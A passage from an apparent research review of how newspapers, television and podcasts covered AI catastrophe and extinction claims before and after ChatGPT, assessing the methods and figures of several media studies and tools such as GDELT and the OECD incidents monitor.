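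The frame is also a doubtful measure of catastrophe claims. Its subject is autonomous weapons, and the search terms included "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" and the number of a Pentagon directive, as well as "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". An article about a UN meeting on weapons law would count even if nobody at the meeting mentioned mass death. So could an article about a city's ban on facial recognition, because the search also accepted "ban" near a mention of AI.

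The search terms Imbrie and colleagues listed would miss Hawking's 2014 warning and a Guardian headline from the same year in which Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". The team left out "terminator" because it brought in too many irrelevant articles.

In a sample of 250 articles, the researchers found "only six" that arguably contained one of the four frames but had not been counted. At that rate, 2.4 percent, the search would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles recorded as having no frame. It found 3,207, so it may well have missed about half of the articles that contained one. The estimate is loose because it rests on only six cases, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1,100 to 6,300.

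The timing of the peak suggests that the coverage was mainly about weapons. Imbrie and colleagues link the peak to heavy outreach in 2015 by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and a smaller rise in 2017 to *Slaughterbots*, a short film about lethal drones. The articles mentioned Musk more than anyone else, but he had spoken publicly about both weapons and extinction, so those mentions don't help to separate the two subjects.

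The competition and end-of-work frames also peaked as shares in 2015. Because the three frames cover such different subjects, the most likely common cause is a change in the total number of AI articles, the denominator of each share. Many more articles about product announcements after 2015 would have reduced all three shares even if journalists had kept writing about weapons, rivalry and jobs as often as before. The 2015 peak is reasonable evidence that autonomous weapons were prominent in a still small body of AI news, but weak evidence about extinction claims.

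### Robots and algorithms

In *Robots vs algorithmes*, the French sociologists Crépel and Cardon (2022) treated weapons and extinction separately in at least one stage of their analysis. They collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms, published from 2015 to 2019 by 47 national newspapers and news sites, 27 American and 20 British. Coverage of AI and algorithms grew by 163 percent over those five years, while the number of articles about art, culture, the economy or technology in general stayed fairly stable.

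To map criticism of AI, the researchers labeled 2,000 headlines by hand and used them to train a text classifier, correcting its results over several rounds. A headline counted as critical if it contained something explicitly negative about a computing system, so "Robots put jobs at risk" qualified but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The classifier selected 2,091 articles, or 7.1 percent, and this share was fairly stable over the period.

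The next step was to build a network of 2,991 terms from the full text of those articles, with a link between two terms whenever they appeared in the same sentence. Software arranged the network so that closely linked terms sat near each other, then divided it into 23 clusters. It assigned each article to one cluster, and the researchers named the clusters after reading their main terms. The five largest made up about three-quarters of the critical articles:

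| Cluster | Share of critical articles |
|---|---|
| Web algorithms | 22% |
| Future of AI | 18% |
| Job automation | 14% |
| Killer robots | 11% |
| Facial recognition | 10% |

Web algorithms and Future of AI lay at opposite ends of the map. Between them, Crépel and Cardon saw a gradual shift from software built into everyday services to machines that act on their own. They used this distinction to divide the map into two parts, "Algorithms", with 47 percent of the critical articles, and "Robots", with 53 percent.

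In the Robots articles, the victims were usually "humans" or "humankind", typical verbs included "destroy", "enslave" and "surpass", and the time references were phrases such as "the next 50 years" and "coming decades". The Algorithms articles named particular groups, such as women, children or black patients, used verbs such as "censor", "spy" and "discriminate", and referred to "this week" or "recent months". Crépel and Cardon call the first kind of writing prophecy and the second criticism. In their view, criticism identifies who is responsible and what a regulator could do, while prophecy describes a general threat that is hard to attribute to anyone. Their word lists do not entirely fit this distinction, since "ban", "petition" and "human oversight" were all prominent in the Robots articles.

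Crépel and Cardon chose the dividing line to make the two halves similar in size, so the near-even split does not measure how much prophecy newspapers published. The Robots half also included articles about job losses, self-driving cars and sex robots. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, the team's companion paper, describes this half as covering threats to "our physical security or our economic model", and only some of the threats to physical security would be catastrophe claims.

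The Future of AI cluster is a closer match. It includes a 2016 Express headline in which an expert warned that AI could destroy humanity "within decades". But it also includes a Guardian article about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that AI will create a "useless class" of people, which is a forecast about work. The classifier used only headlines, so the map omits articles that warned of extinction in the body text under a neutral headline.

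Crépel and Cardon found that newspapers published Future of AI articles steadily throughout the five years. If the number stayed roughly level while total AI coverage grew by 163 percent, these articles' share of AI coverage fell by more than half. Killer robots articles were concentrated in 2017 and 2018 and declined in 2019. CSET's peak came earlier, in 2015, partly because CSET reported a share of articles rather than a number. The British newspapers that Crépel and Cardon studied may also have covered the weapons debate differently.

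Scholars, too, have treated a warning about weapons as one about extinction. The abstract of the English version, *Robots vs algorithms* (2022), opens with a 2015 letter signed by Musk, Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky, and describes it as a warning of "existential risks facing humanity". Those names fit the July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control and warned of an arms race and of cheap tools for assassination and ethnic killing. It did not predict human extinction. A separate letter from January 2015 had called for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Newspapers covered both within seven months, often with the same famous signatories, so a researcher coding the articles years later could easily put both letters in the same category.

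### Whether coverage grew darker

Researchers have also disagreed about whether AI news became more negative before ChatGPT. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) conclude most clearly that it did. For *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, they analyzed 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Their software started from a list of positive and negative words and scored other words by how closely they were related to those on the list. By this measure, the four outlets became more critical over time. References to specific risks also increased, and more than half of all the articles contained at least one.

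For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), three trained coders read a sample of 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Benefits appeared in 52.9 percent of the articles and risks in 47.6 percent. The number of negative articles grew, especially in 2018, when the topic "Threat" also peaked. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal used software to score the tone of news about AI. They found that it was mostly positive and rejected the idea that the press was biased against the technology.

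These results can both be right, because Garvey and Maskal asked whether coverage was negative overall, while Nguyen and Hekman asked whether it was becoming more negative. Coverage can be mostly positive throughout a decade and still become less so each year. The studies also covered different periods. Fast and Horvitz found two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one, but their data ended in mid-2016, before the rise in negative articles that Chuan and colleagues saw in 2018.

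Small samples make the early years hard to judge. Based on the percentages that Chuan and colleagues report, their sample contained about 10 articles from 2014, 67 from 2016 and 142 from 2018. A single article therefore moves the 2014 figure by about ten percentage points. They also reported the growth in negative articles as a count, which would have risen anyway as the sample grew.

The choice of newspapers also affects the result. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning outlets than in conservative-leaning ones. According to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023), the articles dated from May 2019 to May 2021, and the outlets included the liberal-leaning New York Times and Washington Post and the conservative-leaning Wall Street Journal and New York Post. In Nguyen and Hekman's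 data, the New York Times and the Guardian were slightly more negative than Wired and Gizmodo. They point out that both newspapers lean left and that center-right papers might look different. Chuan and colleagues had only 14 articles from the New York Post, compared with 1,475 from the New York Times.

AI coverage may have become more negative partly for reasons that had little to do with AI. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines in popular American outlets, on all subjects, became more negative between 2000 and 2019, and that more of them expressed fear. A comparison over time would need to adjust for this trend, as Piper and Pearman's comparison of regions adjusted for negative tone. Article length also complicates the comparison, because a longer article has more chances to mention a risk, and the average AI article in Nguyen and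 Hekman's set grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020.

Even if coverage of AI did become more negative, that would be weak evidence of more attention to catastrophe claims. Nguyen and Hekman searched for four kinds of risk, all of them mainly present harms: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. Bias was the most common, and they had no category for existential risk. The partisan gap in the Virginia Tech research also seems to come largely from concern that AI magnifies social biases. In the American newspapers, ethics rose from 8.1 percent of articles in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018, a much better documented change than the rise of "Threat". The coders found that articles were rather vague about threats to human existence and more specific about misuse, privacy and lost jobs. Newspapers probably became more critical of AI in the late 2010s chiefly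 because they were reporting more of the damage it was already doing.

### The size of the catastrophe share

No study of this period counted catastrophe claims as such. The nearest categories give very different shares:

| Study | Nearest category | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | Killer Robots frame | 2012–2020 | 0.4% of AI articles |
| Crépel and Cardon | Future of AI cluster | 2015–2019 | 1.3% of AI and algorithm articles |
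| Fast and Horvitz | Loss of control | 1986–2016 | under 3% of AI and robot paragraphs |
| Nguyen and Hekman | A.I. Weapons frame | 2010–2021 | 3.6% of AI articles |
| Chuan and colleagues | Threat as main topic | 2009–2018 | 8.5% of sampled AI articles |

The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest, and most of the difference probably comes from the methods. Imbrie and colleagues divided by a total that included many press releases, while Crépel and Cardon required a negative headline. "Threat" is a broad label that could cover more than human extinction, and the 8.5 percent represents only 34 articles. None of the figures is a reliable upper or lower limit, because each category includes stories that make no catastrophe claim and omits others that do. By every measure, though, the subject was a small part of AI news. Even the broadest category was the main topic of fewer than one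 article in eleven.

The growth in AI coverage as a whole is much better established, because all five teams recorded it using different outlets and search terms. They disagree about when it stopped. Nguyen and Hekman's four outlets published the most AI articles in 2018 and fewer after that, while the number of AI articles in CSET's archive was still growing rapidly in 2020. Unless the share of AI articles warning of catastrophe fell as fast as coverage grew, newspapers were printing more of these warnings at the end of the 2010s than at the start.

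The evidence that the share peaked early is weaker. The share was highest in 2015 in CSET's figures, and the steady output of Future of AI articles in a growing field suggests a decline from about the same time. But Chuan and colleagues found their highest level of "Threat" in 2018. It seems most likely that the share peaked early and then fell as business and product news multiplied, but this pattern could partly reflect the weapons campaign and the changing contents of a database. None of the five studies has data for June 2021 to November 2022, the last eighteen months before ChatGPT. Shen's count of Wall Street Journal articles covers those months, but it combines AI risks of every kind.

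## Newspaper coverage since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and AI news then increased so steeply that almost every AI topic got more coverage. It is therefore fairly easy to establish that catastrophe claims became more numerous, but much harder to tell whether they became a larger share of AI news. The best evidence on their share covers only the first six months after the release.

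### The growth of AI news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They took a list of the most visited English-language news sites, dropped those that require a subscription, and kept 18, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail, Forbes and the Times of India. Google searches of these sites returned 15,539 articles. They removed more than half of these because they were duplicates or their text did not mention AI, which left 5,846 articles about AI.

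The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold. The paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold, which does not match its monthly figures. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while Fox News published so little before the release that only about 1 percent of its articles came from the first six months. The average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

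The sixfold figure may be too high. One of the three search terms was "ChatGPT", a name journalists could not have used in the first half of the period. Ryazanov and colleagues also note signs that Google favors recent pages, and they were still collecting articles in June 2023, when the oldest were a year old. But these problems seem unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period, from January 2018 to November 2023. They collected 24,827 articles from 703 outlets about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and found that coverage spiked around major AI developments and policy discussions. They searched for the names of particular models together with the company's name, because a search for Google's PaLM alone also returned articles about palms. Their archive can't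 be used to measure how much AI news grew overall, since it would leave out articles about other kinds of AI, such as a 2019 article about self-driving cars.

Xian and colleagues sorted the articles into ten topics, including business, education, healthcare, and regulation and security. None of the ten was about catastrophe. The archive includes a Wall Street Journal article headlined "How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?", which they probably put under regulation and security with news about ordinary regulation.

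The tone of the articles was mostly neutral to positive, except in articles about regulation and security, where it was neutral to negative. Press releases help explain this, since PR Newswire and Business Wire supplied 3,076 of the articles, or 12 percent, while the New York Times supplied 128.

### How frame semantics works

Ryazanov and colleagues used frame semantics to study how the language of AI news had changed. In this theory, a word calls up a typical situation and the roles people and things play in it. A semantic frame is narrower than a frame in Entman's sense because it belongs to a single word or phrase rather than a whole story.

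Ryazanov and colleagues give the example "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" signals a frame named Warning, in which "artists" fills the role of Speaker and "against using AI-generated images" fills the role of Topic. The researchers used a program to label the frames and roles in all 49,120 sentences in their archive that mentioned AI. It found 420,155 frames, and they compared how common each type was before and after ChatGPT's release.

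Unlike a word count, this method identifies the role AI plays in a warning. "AI warns drivers about ice" and "Scientists warn about AI" both contain a warning and AI, but only the second presents AI as a danger. AI was part of the message in 47 percent of the Warning frames and part of the topic in 30 percent. In another 18 percent it was part of the speaker, as in "AI experts warn".

The method also misses some catastrophe claims because the program analyzed only sentences that named AI. If a reporter wrote "AI is improving quickly. It could kill us all," the program would skip the second sentence.

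### AI as an actor

Predictions that AI will take control usually describe it as something that thinks or acts for itself, so how journalists describe AI has some bearing on catastrophe claims. Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences in which AI did something normally reserved for people, such as thinking, deciding or speaking. The number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent.

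Before ChatGPT, more than a fifth of these sentences came from one type of entertainment story, in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age. Afterward, journalists more often wrote that AI had said or answered something, because they were quoting chatbots, which has little to do with machines pursuing their own goals.

The two people who checked these sentences by hand gave the same label to only 65 percent of the earlier sentences and 59.5 percent of the later ones. After the release, one counted more sentences that attributed emotions to AI (21, up from 12) and the other counted fewer (2, down from 7). The evidence that journalists described AI as a more human-like actor is therefore weak, apart from the obvious increase in talking chatbots.

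Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. Similarly, the number of articles that mentioned it rose from 15 before ChatGPT's release to 100 after it, but their share of AI articles stayed at about 1.9 percent.

### AI as a danger

Ryazanov and colleagues picked out 19 semantic frames connected with danger. Together, these rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames. The table shows the frames that changed most, along with two whose names suggest catastrophe.

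| Semantic frame | Before | After | Growth in number | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 22.8 times | 3.0 times |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 14.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | 10.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Killing | 45 | 430 | 9.6 times | 1.3 times (could be chance) |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 6.8 times | 0.9 times (could be chance) |
| All 19 danger frames | 861 | 8,146 | 9.5 times | 1.25 times |

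The first three frames account for the entire net increase in share. The other 16 together grew at about the same rate as AI news.

The Catastrophe frame is a poor measure of catastrophe claims. The program detects words for disasters, so a sentence about using AI to predict floods could count. "Experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity" would count under Warning, but so would a warning about students cheating with chatbots.

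Two of the researchers therefore read 400 sentences that contained danger frames, 200 from each period, and independently recorded what the danger was. The table gives both sets of results.

| | Before, reader 1 | Before, reader 2 | After, reader 1 | After, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sentences read | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| AI is the source of the danger | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |
| Danger is existential | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
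| Existential, as a share of sentences where AI is the source | 33% | 34% | 26% | 26% |

Existential risk accounted for about 17 percent of danger sentences after ChatGPT's release, up from 11 percent before. But its share of the sentences that presented AI as the source of the danger fell from a third to a quarter, because mentions of other dangers grew faster, especially crime and cheating, lost jobs, and vague "AI risks". Many danger sentences before the release had described AI as a solution, for example as a tool for preventing harm, and these became much less common.

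The two sets of results can be combined to estimate how existential risk changed as a share of all language about AI:

change in share = change in danger frames' share × change in the existential part of danger sentences

The first factor is 1.25. The second is 1.43 for one reader and 1.67 for the other, so the share grew by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1. The same calculation with raw numbers gives 14 to 16 times as many existential sentences as before. Both estimates assume that a typical danger sentence contained about the same number of danger frames in both periods.

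These estimates rest on few sentences, so their margins of error are wide. Allowing for sampling error, the share could have stayed almost flat or more than tripled. Even at the low end, the number of existential sentences would have risen more than eightfold. The growth in number is therefore well supported, while the growth in share is likely but uncertain. Because the researchers counted sentences, some of the growth may also come from longer discussions within stories rather than more stories.

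ChatGPT may not have caused the change in share, since the second six months also included the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Because of those events, the average for those months probably overstates how often catastrophe claims appeared in a quieter period. It also leaves out most of the coverage of the extinction statement, because the data ended on May 31, 2023, one day after the statement.

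### Where existential risk ranks in 27 countries

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers a longer period, January 2022 to October 2024, but reports only totals for the whole period, so it can't show a trend. It does show how much coverage existential risk received compared with other problems. The researchers defined existential risk as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilization because of AI, which is close to a catastrophe claim. Of the 42,853 AI articles they collected, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk.

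| Category | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs, deception and election interference) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance and mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as sexual images and hate speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth among the six categories that GPT-4o could recognize well enough for the researchers to include. Among all 12 categories, it ranked ninth by number of individual harms, with 1,647 of 47,731, or 3.5 percent.

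GPT-4o flagged about 1,180 articles as mentioning existential risk, or 2.8 percent of the AI articles collected, but its errors probably inflated that figure. If its precision and recall on individual harms also held for whole articles, the true figure would be about 2.2 percent. It would be closer to 1.5 percent if the false flags were scattered at random across articles, as the earlier estimate assumed.

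The category also omits some catastrophe claims. The researchers classed chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons under content safety, so a warning about an AI-designed plague could be counted there instead. But they classed AI-driven war and cyber conflict as existential, so the category may include stories that did not predict mass death.

Existential risk received the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent of articles reporting harms. The share was 6.7 percent in North America and lowest in Africa. In their discussion, Allaham and colleagues rank existential risk fourth in Europe, but by their own percentages it is fifth, behind content safety at 11.5 percent.

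### Political leaning

Allaham and colleagues also grouped outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Across all regions, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles reporting harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those in left-leaning outlets.

Geography may explain part of this gap. Right-leaning outlets supplied 12.1 percent of the European articles and left-leaning ones 2.5 percent, while in North America right-leaning outlets were the smallest group. Europe had more coverage of existential risk overall, so the right-leaning average would be higher even if left and right covered the subject equally within each region.

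The researchers report that 23.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk and 61.5 percent covered societal risks. There were very few of these articles. Both percentages would fit a total of 13, with three mentioning existential risk and eight covering societal risks.

The team's six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, has more evidence on the United States. Its category closest to catastrophe claims is a broad one, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The amount of US coverage in this category differed by political leaning, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

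Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also raised different concerns. Left-leaning outlets wrote about weak safeguards and ChatGPT's lack of "a real moral compass". Right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, including the possibility that AI could "annihilate humankind". The researchers chose these examples and did not count the articles of each kind, but the examples suggest that the same percentage could represent very different amounts of catastrophe coverage.

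Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business counted as right of center in this study, while the right-leaning group consisted largely of commentary sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. This group paid less attention to socioeconomic and environmental harms than left-leaning outlets did (25.7 percent of articles compared with 36.7 percent) and more to misuse of AI by malicious actors (43.1 percent compared with 36.2 percent). Much of its coverage of misuse accused governments of making AI "woke" or of using it to remove conservative opinions from the internet.

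The earlier finding that liberal-leaning newspapers were more averse to AI is consistent with this, because a newspaper can be very critical of biased algorithms while saying little about extinction.

### Differences between the six countries

The share of articles in the broad safety category also varied by country:

| Country | Articles reporting harms | Share in the safety category | Rank among seven categories |
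|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 266 | 21.4% | 4th |
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1% | 4th |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18.9% | 4th |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4% | 5th |
| India | 1,255 | 14.8% | 6th |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4% | 6th |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the United States and India or Australia, but it could explain Israel's lead over the United States, because the Israeli figure could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction. In every country, the leading category was either malicious use or socioeconomic and environmental harm.

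The researchers concluded that the news media covered tangible effects on society more than technical failures. Vicsek and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 208 articles from three American dailies and similarly found that the coverage was cautious and concentrated on present uses of AI. Anthis and colleagues used topic models on a far larger newspaper archive and found a dispute over slowing AI down, but that topic is too broad to measure catastrophe claims.

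### More reported harms without a larger share

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which extends to the present, automatically collects news reports and groups those about the same event. An event counts as an incident if AI caused harm, and as a hazard if the event could plausibly lead to harm. By early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

The number of reported AI incidents has been rising, but AI news has grown at least as fast. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation from January, describes reported incidents as increasing in number but stable relative to all AI-related events. According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The two descriptions may refer to different periods.

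This trend covers almost every kind of harm. The 18 newest entries in early December 2026 included a South Korean student who used AI to cheat in exams, a romance scam in Taiwan and a copied dress design in Vietnam. One entry reported an extinction claim by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, who warned that unregulated AI could end humanity within years. Another reported that the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had warned of catastrophic risks from AI. The monitor lists both warnings as hazards.

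Catastrophe claims could therefore have become more common while the overall share stayed flat or fell. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper published in February 2026, divides the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes took a growing share of coverage, some took a declining share, and others came and went.

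The monitor is also badly suited to measuring surges because it counts events, so a warning can be a single entry whether it appears in one newspaper or in thousands of articles. The grouping is also imperfect. In early December, the list had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, both attributing it partly to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's encryption.

### Which figures can be compared

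| Study | Sources | Period | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free English-language news sites | June to November 2022 | Existential danger | About 11% of danger sentences |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | The same 18 sites | December 2022 to May 2023 | Existential danger | About 17% of danger sentences |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 168 free English-language news sites | January 2022 to October 2024 | Extinction or collapse of civilization | 7.2% of articles reporting harms; 2.8% of AI articles |
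| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 115 free English-language news sites | January 2022 to October 2024 | AI safety, failures and limitations | 19% of articles reporting harms; 7.6% of AI articles |
| Shen | Wall Street Journal | 2025 | AI risk of any kind | 7.7% of all articles |
| OECD monitor | News reports worldwide | To December 2026 | Any harm or plausible harm from AI | No separate figure for catastrophe |

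Only the first two rows show a change over time, because they use the same sources, definition and readers. Their percentages can't be compared with those in the other rows, because a sentence that already contains a word for danger is much more likely to mention extinction than an ordinary article about AI is.

The articles in the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues are almost certainly a subset of those in their 27-country study. The United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa supplied 31,252 articles to the larger study, exactly the number in the smaller one. Most of the difference between 7.2 and 19 percent therefore probably comes from the definitions. The broader category includes chatbots that make mistakes and systems that nobody can explain.

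Shen's 7.7 percent is a share of everything the Journal published, so it can't be compared with the 7.2 percent for existential risk. The 2.8 percent falls within the range of 0.4 to 8.5 percent from before ChatGPT, but the outlets and definitions are different, so the comparison can't measure a trend. The figures in the table that isolate existential risk stop in October 2024, almost two years before the Coxon post.

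## Television, podcasts and online video

Television archives could help fill the gap after October 2024. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, records television news, and GDELT builds tools for searching what people said on a given channel and day. But nobody appears to have published a count of AI extinction warnings on American or British television for May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, or for September 2026, when Coxon resigned. The available evidence is counts of related subjects and journalists' impressions.

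### From captions to a percentage

American news programs usually carry closed captions, a written version of the speech for viewers who can't hear it. GDELT's Television Explorer searches those captions. The first version counted matching sentences, but the average length of a caption sentence varies between channels, which made comparisons difficult. The second version, announced in GDELT Project's *The New Television Explorer Launches!*, divides each broadcast into 15-second clips, so a half-hour program has 120. The measure is then:

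share of airtime = clips that contain the search terms ÷ all clips monitored on that channel

Suppose a channel has 4,800 monitored 15-second clips in a day, and 24 of them, or 0.5 percent, contain both "AI" and "extinction". Those clips total six minutes, but the channel may have spent much less time on the subject, since the whole clip counts even if the subject comes up only briefly. It may also have spent much more, because people can discuss extinction for an hour and seldom use both words in the same clip.

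Captions average about 2.3 words per second, so a 15-second clip contains roughly 35 words. If a host introduces an AI researcher and the researcher mentions extinction half a minute later, no clip will contain both terms. Users can extend the search to the clips before and after, for a total of 45 seconds. This finds more of these exchanges, but it would also match an AI story followed by an item about whales facing extinction.

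The GDELT Project's caption search finds only the exact words entered. According to its instructions, "russia" does not match "russian", so a search for "extinction" would miss "extinct". It would also miss Coxon's comment to a host on MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) that AI could mean "lights out" for humanity, reported in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026). As with newspapers, a short list of search terms probably misses much of the relevant coverage.

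### Errors in the captions and the total

Captioners' mistakes affect the results of caption searches. People transcribe most captions, which makes them more accurate than machine transcripts but often less complete, according to one of the GDELT Project's *Behind The Scenes* posts. GDELT has machine-transcribed 5.15 million broadcasts that had no captions. Researchers who combine the two kinds of text could mistake the effects of different transcription methods for changes in news coverage.

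Advertising affects the total that researchers divide by when they calculate a topic's share of coverage. *A Look At 16 Years Of Advertising Density On Television News* covers 6.2 billion seconds of airtime, of which 82.8 percent had captions. Most advertisements had no captions, so a caption search leaves them out, but those with captions make up about 8 percent of captioned airtime. The proportion of advertising also changes over time, and CNN's fell sharply in the last two years of the data. GDELT plans to remove advertisements from the next version of the Explorer.

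The choice of channels can matter more than either problem. The Explorer covers 163 stations, including BBC News and Al Jazeera, but not all of them for the full period since 2009, and it leaves out comedy and entertainment shows. Even the main American cable news channels can differ so much that a study of one could give a poor idea of the others. In an analysis of 15-second clips, the *Columbia Journalism Review* found that MSNBC had mentioned Trump and fascism together 3,032 times since 2022, about 3.5 times as often as CNN and 4.5 times as often as Fox News.

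Comparing 2023 with 2026 is harder still because the tools have changed. A cyberattack hit the Internet Archive in October 2024, and GDELT later had to bring its television explorers back online. The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* describes a search of on-screen text that the project tested in June 2026. The search measures how many seconds a word is visible anywhere on the screen, so a scrolling headline counts even if the presenter is talking about something else. A caption share from May 2023 would not be comparable with a total of on-screen seconds from September 2026.

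A consistent count still looks feasible. The GDELT Project's *Tracing How CNN, MSNBC/MSNOW & Fox News Have Covered The Reflecting Pool Story* counted daily spoken mentions of a much smaller news story in 2026. Researchers could also track faces. *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV News* (2020) combined caption searches with software that identified people on screen and timed their appearances. Tracking faces would capture all of Coxon's interviews, whatever words he used, but not other people's discussions of him.

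### The nearest published counts

The closest published measure is of ChatGPT coverage, in CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Columbia University's Tow Center used GDELT data for the article, which was published about six months after the chatbot's release. Television stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023. Business channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, CNBC most of all, and CNN and Fox News mentioned it more than MSNBC.

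The interest did not last on every channel. In an undated note, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels*, the GDELT Project reported few mentions on mainstream channels, while business channels kept covering OpenAI. By April 2024, the company had largely disappeared from television news, according to GDELT's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024).

These figures do not measure catastrophe claims. CNBC mostly covered what the companies were doing, and the count includes reports on OpenAI's revenue but leaves out interviews about extinction that never name ChatGPT.

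Researchers have measured television coverage of climate change, another global risk, more thoroughly. In *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, the watchdog group Media Matters counted 201 segments on ABC, CBS and NBC, which averaged two and a half minutes and lasted 8 hours and 25 minutes in total. Total airtime was 35 percent lower than in 2024 and well below the 23 hours of 2022. Unlike clip matching, this method measures how long the networks spent on a subject, and it would work equally well for AI extinction.

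### What journalists noticed in 2023 and 2026

On the day the extinction statement appeared, CNN's media newsletter, Reliable Sources, criticized news organizations for treating it as "just another headline". Some major outlets had no article about it on their homepages. The newsletter compared the coverage to that of the early weeks of the pandemic, when newsrooms reported on the virus without conveying how serious it was.

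In September 2026 a Fox News columnist described a "tidal wave" of coverage and wrote that after Coxon's post, television had "raced to put him on the air". Coxon spoke to Bret Baier on Fox and to MS NOW. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* lists interviews with Wired, Time and Axios within days, and its writer was astonished that something that was not news had drawn such a large reaction.

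These accounts make it likely that television gave the warning more attention in 2026, but they are journalists' observations, not measurements. The CNN writer objected mainly to a lack of urgency, which is possible even when there are many stories. The Fox columnist wrote about the amount of coverage and doubted that most of the media had joined the "doomsayers". Neither gave a number of stories or minutes, so the two articles don't show how much coverage grew.

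### Turning podcasts into data

Podcasts rarely come with searchable captions, so researchers usually start by transcribing them with speech recognition software. The service that Koçak and colleagues used for the study described below reports 98 percent accuracy. At that rate, about 540 words would be wrong in a three-hour conversation of 27,000 words. Errors are especially likely in names and unusual terms such as "p(doom)", which are often the words a researcher wants to find.

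The next step is to identify who is speaking, because otherwise a host's question about extinction looks the same as a guest's warning. For *NaturalVoices* (2025), a collection of more than 6,790 podcast episodes, researchers used software to separate the voices in each episode and label them "SPEAKER_00", "SPEAKER_01" and so on. The labels start afresh with every episode, so to find out how often one person warned about AI on different shows, a researcher would still have to match the voices to names, for example by using episode titles and descriptions.

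No complete list of podcasts exists, so researchers can't calculate what share of all episodes contain a catastrophe claim. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) describes what is probably the nearest thing, a collection of 1.1 million transcripts. It includes most English-language podcasts available in May and June 2020 through public RSS feeds, the files that tell podcast apps about new episodes. Only 370,000 of the episodes have information about who spoke when. The collection also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and it would miss a show available only on a video site or inside one company's app.

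### Disagreement on the Lex Fridman Podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) closely examines one show, the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose long interviews often feature AI researchers and executives. The paper covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable.

They divided the transcripts by guest and left out what Fridman said. Two language models, Claude and DeepSeek, independently summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined the summaries. The same three models then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment, and added premises that the guest seemed to assume but didn't state.

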